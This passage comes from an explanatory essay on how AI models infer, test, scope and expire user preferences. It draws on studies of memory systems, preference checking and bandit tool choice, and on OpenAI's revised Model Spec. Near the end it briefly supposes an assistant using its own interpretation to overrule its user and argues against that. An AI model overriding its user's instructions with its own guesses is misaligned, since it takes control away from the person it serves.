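Personalising also made the models less accurate. They answered 65.2% of the problems correctly when they knew nothing about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Two thirds of the drop occurred even when the models didn't have to ask, which suggests that they struggled to solve a problem and satisfy a list of preferences at the same time. An assistant might avoid this by checking the founder's forecast first and then deciding how to tell her about the errors, though the study didn't test that.

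The simulated users answered only what the model asked. Real users often object when an answer doesn't suit them, and their objections can be very useful. In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with simulated users who pointed out any preference a reply had missed. An assistant using the memory system MemOS satisfied these users 55% of the time on the first attempt and 80% within two attempts.

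A good first attempt can therefore replace a question if the user can easily correct it. The founder can correct the tone of a review in a few words, but her agent should show her the draft of an email to her business partner before sending it, because she can't correct it afterward.

### What should it write down?

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for checking inferred preferences against several examples of a user's behaviour. In the writing tasks, the assistant writes an email or summary from its current guess about the user's preferences. It then compares the result with the user's own version and revises the guess to explain the differences, up to three times. It also splits compound guesses, so if only half of "use conditional expressions and emojis" is right, it can keep that half.

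A model then scores each part of the guess against the user's other examples, from −2 for an example that strongly contradicts it to +2 for one that strongly confirms it. The method discards any part that averages below 0.25 across at least two examples.

This minimum protects a guess from being dropped because of one faulty score. The method can still adopt a guess after a single example, so "prefers brutal honesty" could affect the founder's next request. That is reasonable for a guess the method keeps testing, but a lasting profile needs more evidence. The assistant should record the founder's request at once, but draw a general conclusion only after she has asked for the same thing on separate days or confirmed the conclusion herself.

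The checking step improved results by 7.0 points in a game of collecting objects, 5.2 in writing summaries and 1.6 in writing emails, on a scale where 0 means no knowledge of the user and 100 means perfect knowledge. The complete method, which also included the repeated revisions, processed about six times as much text as the simplest version. These gains are modest for the extra processing, but the simulated users had fixed preferences and no moods. Checking should help more with real people, who sometimes ask for things they want only temporarily.

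Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tried showing the model the user's earlier writing, with no inferred preferences. This worked about as well as their method on emails and better on summaries. Combining the two worked best. On emails, the combination scored 1.64 on a scale from −2 to +2 for how well the writing fitted the user's preferences, compared with 1.10 for the inferred preferences alone and 1.11 for the examples alone. An assistant should therefore keep the founder's original sentence, and the plan it referred to, beside its conclusion, so that it can reconsider the conclusion later without relying on its own summary.

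Liu and colleagues describe newer memory systems that manage the whole collection of notes by merging related notes, strengthening relevant ones and letting obsolete ones fade. In their test, GPT-4o mini chose the right reply 81% of the time using about 700 tokens of memory selected by MemOS, and 78% of the time with the entire 34,000-token history. The five other specialised memory systems scored between 65% and 74%. So a good selection can be better than the full record, but most selections were worse. All the memory systems also became less accurate after the user talked about unrelated subjects for a while.

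Only the founder's reactions should strengthen a note. If each blunt review also strengthened the note that had caused it, the assistant would grow more certain of her taste without hearing anything from her. A note also shouldn't lose all its weight just because she hasn't shared any work since Christmas and the assistant has had no occasion to use it.

### Testing the guess

An assistant can easily miss a change of preference if it only acts on the guess it considers most likely. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a personal agent that keeps some doubt about its choices between similar tools, such as six services that can order coffee. A small program on the user's device learns from past successes and failures which service the user prefers. The language model only identifies the kind of task and checks whether the user has named a service.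 If she normally uses one coffee shop but names another today, the agent follows her instruction.

The small program is a *bandit* algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options while still learning about them. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) It uses the upper confidence bound method, with its bonus for rarely tried options. If we ignore the wording of the request, the calculation simplifies to:

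score = successes / (tries + 1) + 1 / √(tries + 1)

Suppose the founder has liked 20 of 24 blunt reviews and one of three gentle ones. The score is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 for blunt reviews and 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 for gentle ones, so the assistant stays blunt. Then her taste changes, and she dislikes every blunt review. After ten of these, the score for blunt reviews has fallen to 0.74, and the assistant tries a gentle one. A program that compared only the success rates would need 37 before it switched. Ten is still far too many if she could tell the assistant about the change, but it is a large improvement for preferences that nobody mentions.

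Gan and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated users who each made 500 requests, and replaced every user's preferences with new random ones after the 250th. At the end, the bandit version chose the right tool for 41.6% of new requests, compared with 45.6% when preferences hadn't changed. A version that used only success rates fell from 42.2% to 29.6%. No method could have come close to 100%, because the users' choices varied between requests.

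After the change, the agent had many chances to recover, receiving an average of 25 more requests in each of ten subject areas, with feedback on every one. The change still caused about 42 extra wrong choices per user. That many mistakes may be tolerable for coffee, but not for emails to a business partner.

False feedback also lowered accuracy more than missing feedback did. Reversing a fifth of the feedback lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 37.4%, whereas hiding half of it lowered accuracy only to 42.8%. If an assistant can't tell whether "ouch" is a complaint, it would do better to ignore the word than to count it as approval.

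Keeping the two programs separate seems to matter. When the researchers gave the language model the bandit's probabilities and let it choose, it was right only 25.7% of the time, hardly better than the 23.7% it managed with no information about the user. But the bandit was useful only when requests left the preference unstated. In a test where every ordinary request described what the user wanted, a language model with no record of the user got 93.4% right, while the bandit design got 62.5%. An assistant should therefore go by what the founder says and use her record for whatever she leaves unsaid.

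All of this concerns simulated choices of tools, which are much simpler than values. Still, the idea transfers well to suggestions, because an unwanted suggestion does the user little harm. Every few weeks, the founder's assistant could include consulting in its list of ways to earn money. Her response would be evidence of how she feels about consulting, which her choices from lists without it can't provide. The assistant should also label the suggestion as one it doesn't usually make, so that she isn't unknowingly part of an experiment.

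### How far, and for how long?

What a user wants from an answer can change with the situation. Li and colleagues describe a user who wants technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain language when facing a medical emergency herself. An assistant that notes a user's preference about jargon should therefore also record the situation.

Sometimes the limit depends on who will read the result. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, reports an example from OpenAI's latest rules for its models. A user mentions her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

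Narrow limits have a drawback, because some tasks need preferences from several parts of a user's life. In Liu and colleagues' test, the assistant with MemOS had a first-attempt success rate of only 31% on such tasks, compared with 55% on tasks from a single area. Retrieving twenty memories instead of ten didn't solve the problem and made most of the memory systems perform worse. A reasonable compromise is to store a preference with a narrow scope and widen it when the same preference appears elsewhere. If the founder also asks for blunt comments on a cover letter and a speech, the note can cover written work in general, but not her choice of paint.

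A note's expiry date should depend on how quickly the preference might change. Suppose the assistant is 92% sure that she likes bluntness, and there is a 2% chance each month that her taste flips. If the assistant hears nothing more, its confidence falls to 89% after two months and 76% after a year. At 89%, its confidence is just below the threshold for keeping the note and close to the point where asking her is most useful. So when the note expires, the assistant should ask her whether she still likes bluntness the next time she shares some work, rather than silently delete the note.

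Letting users see, correct and delete notes is a safeguard, and ChatGPT already offers some of this. But ChatGPT writes most of its notes without being asked, so users would have to go looking for them. Explicit controls can also help only partly, as TikTok's "Not Interested" button did. In Liu and colleagues' test, simulated users corrected replies rather than notes, so it doesn't show whether correcting an assistant's notes improves its later answers.

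Deletion can also fail without the user noticing. If the founder deletes "Prefers brutal honesty" but the system keeps the December conversation, a background process could infer the same preference again in January. The system should treat the deletion as a signal that she rejects the conclusion. For something as private as a pregnancy, even a record of the deletion may reveal too much, so she should be able to remove the original conversation and everything derived from it.

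Visible notes also help answer the objection that users can't see an assistant's caution. If the founder asks for brutal honesty, gets it, and a week later receives tactful comments on her speech, she may think the assistant has forgotten her request or is disobeying it. The assistant can prevent this with a short note in the first review that it will be this blunt about the plan and keep its usual tone elsewhere unless she tells it otherwise. It doesn't need to repeat the note every time.

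The note should show her the evidence and the scope, not a theory about her. She can quickly check "Asked for blunt criticism of her business plan on 5 December". She would find it much harder to correct "Probably anxious about money", and might reasonably resent it.

### What OpenAI's rules ask for

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The founder created such a situation by telling the assistant what to do tonight but not what to do next week.

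Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection of the spec explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. The revision also makes human agency one of five core values, so models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value supports showing the founder her notes and telling her about options she hasn't considered. It also counts against making her depend on the assistant's guesses, even if she is happy with them.

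OpenAI's new Model Spec drops most of the detailed style instructions and leaves style more to users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Each user can then get a tone that suits her, but a wrong guess about her taste will affect more of what she reads.

A model with more freedom to interpret its user may start to overrule her. An earlier text, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, explains why the company wants models to follow a "chain of command", made up of its own rules and the instructions of developers and users, instead of pursuing the good of humanity as they see it. If models decided which instructions to obey, it argues, OpenAI "would be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The revised Spec keeps a chain of command, which is compatible with freedom to interpret if the assistant uses its guesses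 about the founder only to fill gaps in her instructions. If she asks for bluntness tonight, the assistant should be blunt, even if her profile suggests that she prefers tact.

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because several considerations support the same answer, which teaches a model little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example arguably has this weakness, since almost anyone would leave the pregnancy out. A request with no stated goal, such as the founder's, would be a better test.

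### The founder's assistant, from December to March

The table shows how an assistant could handle the founder's requests over four months. The assistant doesn't know about the bank meeting until she mentions it.

| When | What it says or does | What it asks | What it stores | What it lets expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December, business plan | Criticises the plan bluntly and says it will keep its usual tone elsewhere | After the review: "Do you have a deadline for this?" | "Asked for blunt criticism of this plan on 5 December. Bank meeting the next day." | Nothing yet |
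| Mid-December, first poem | Comments tactfully | Nothing | That she shared a poem without asking for bluntness | Nothing |
| January, revised plan | Reviews the plan candidly, in its usual tone | "Did the blunt review help, and would you like another?" | "Finds blunt reviews of the plan unpleasant but useful, because one made her fix the forecast. Ask again in spring." | The December request |
| March, ways to earn money | Includes consulting and says that it used to leave it out because of her illness | Whether her health still limits the work she can do | Her answer, with the date | The old note about her illness, if she has recovered |

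In December, the assistant asks about a deadline because she can answer accurately in any mood and the answer affects how long the note should last. Asking whether she always likes bluntness would not help that night. When she shares the poem without instructions, the probability that she likes bluntness in general falls from 56% to 39%, so the assistant has even less reason to apply the note to other subjects.

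By January the meeting is over, and she can judge the blunt review by what it led her to do. If she doesn't answer the question, the December request still expires and the assistant keeps its usual tone. If she says yes, it can give her a second, blunter review right away.

If consulting appeals to her in March and she asks her agent to email a possible client, the agent should show her the draft before sending it, since the client won't know that the tone was only a guess.
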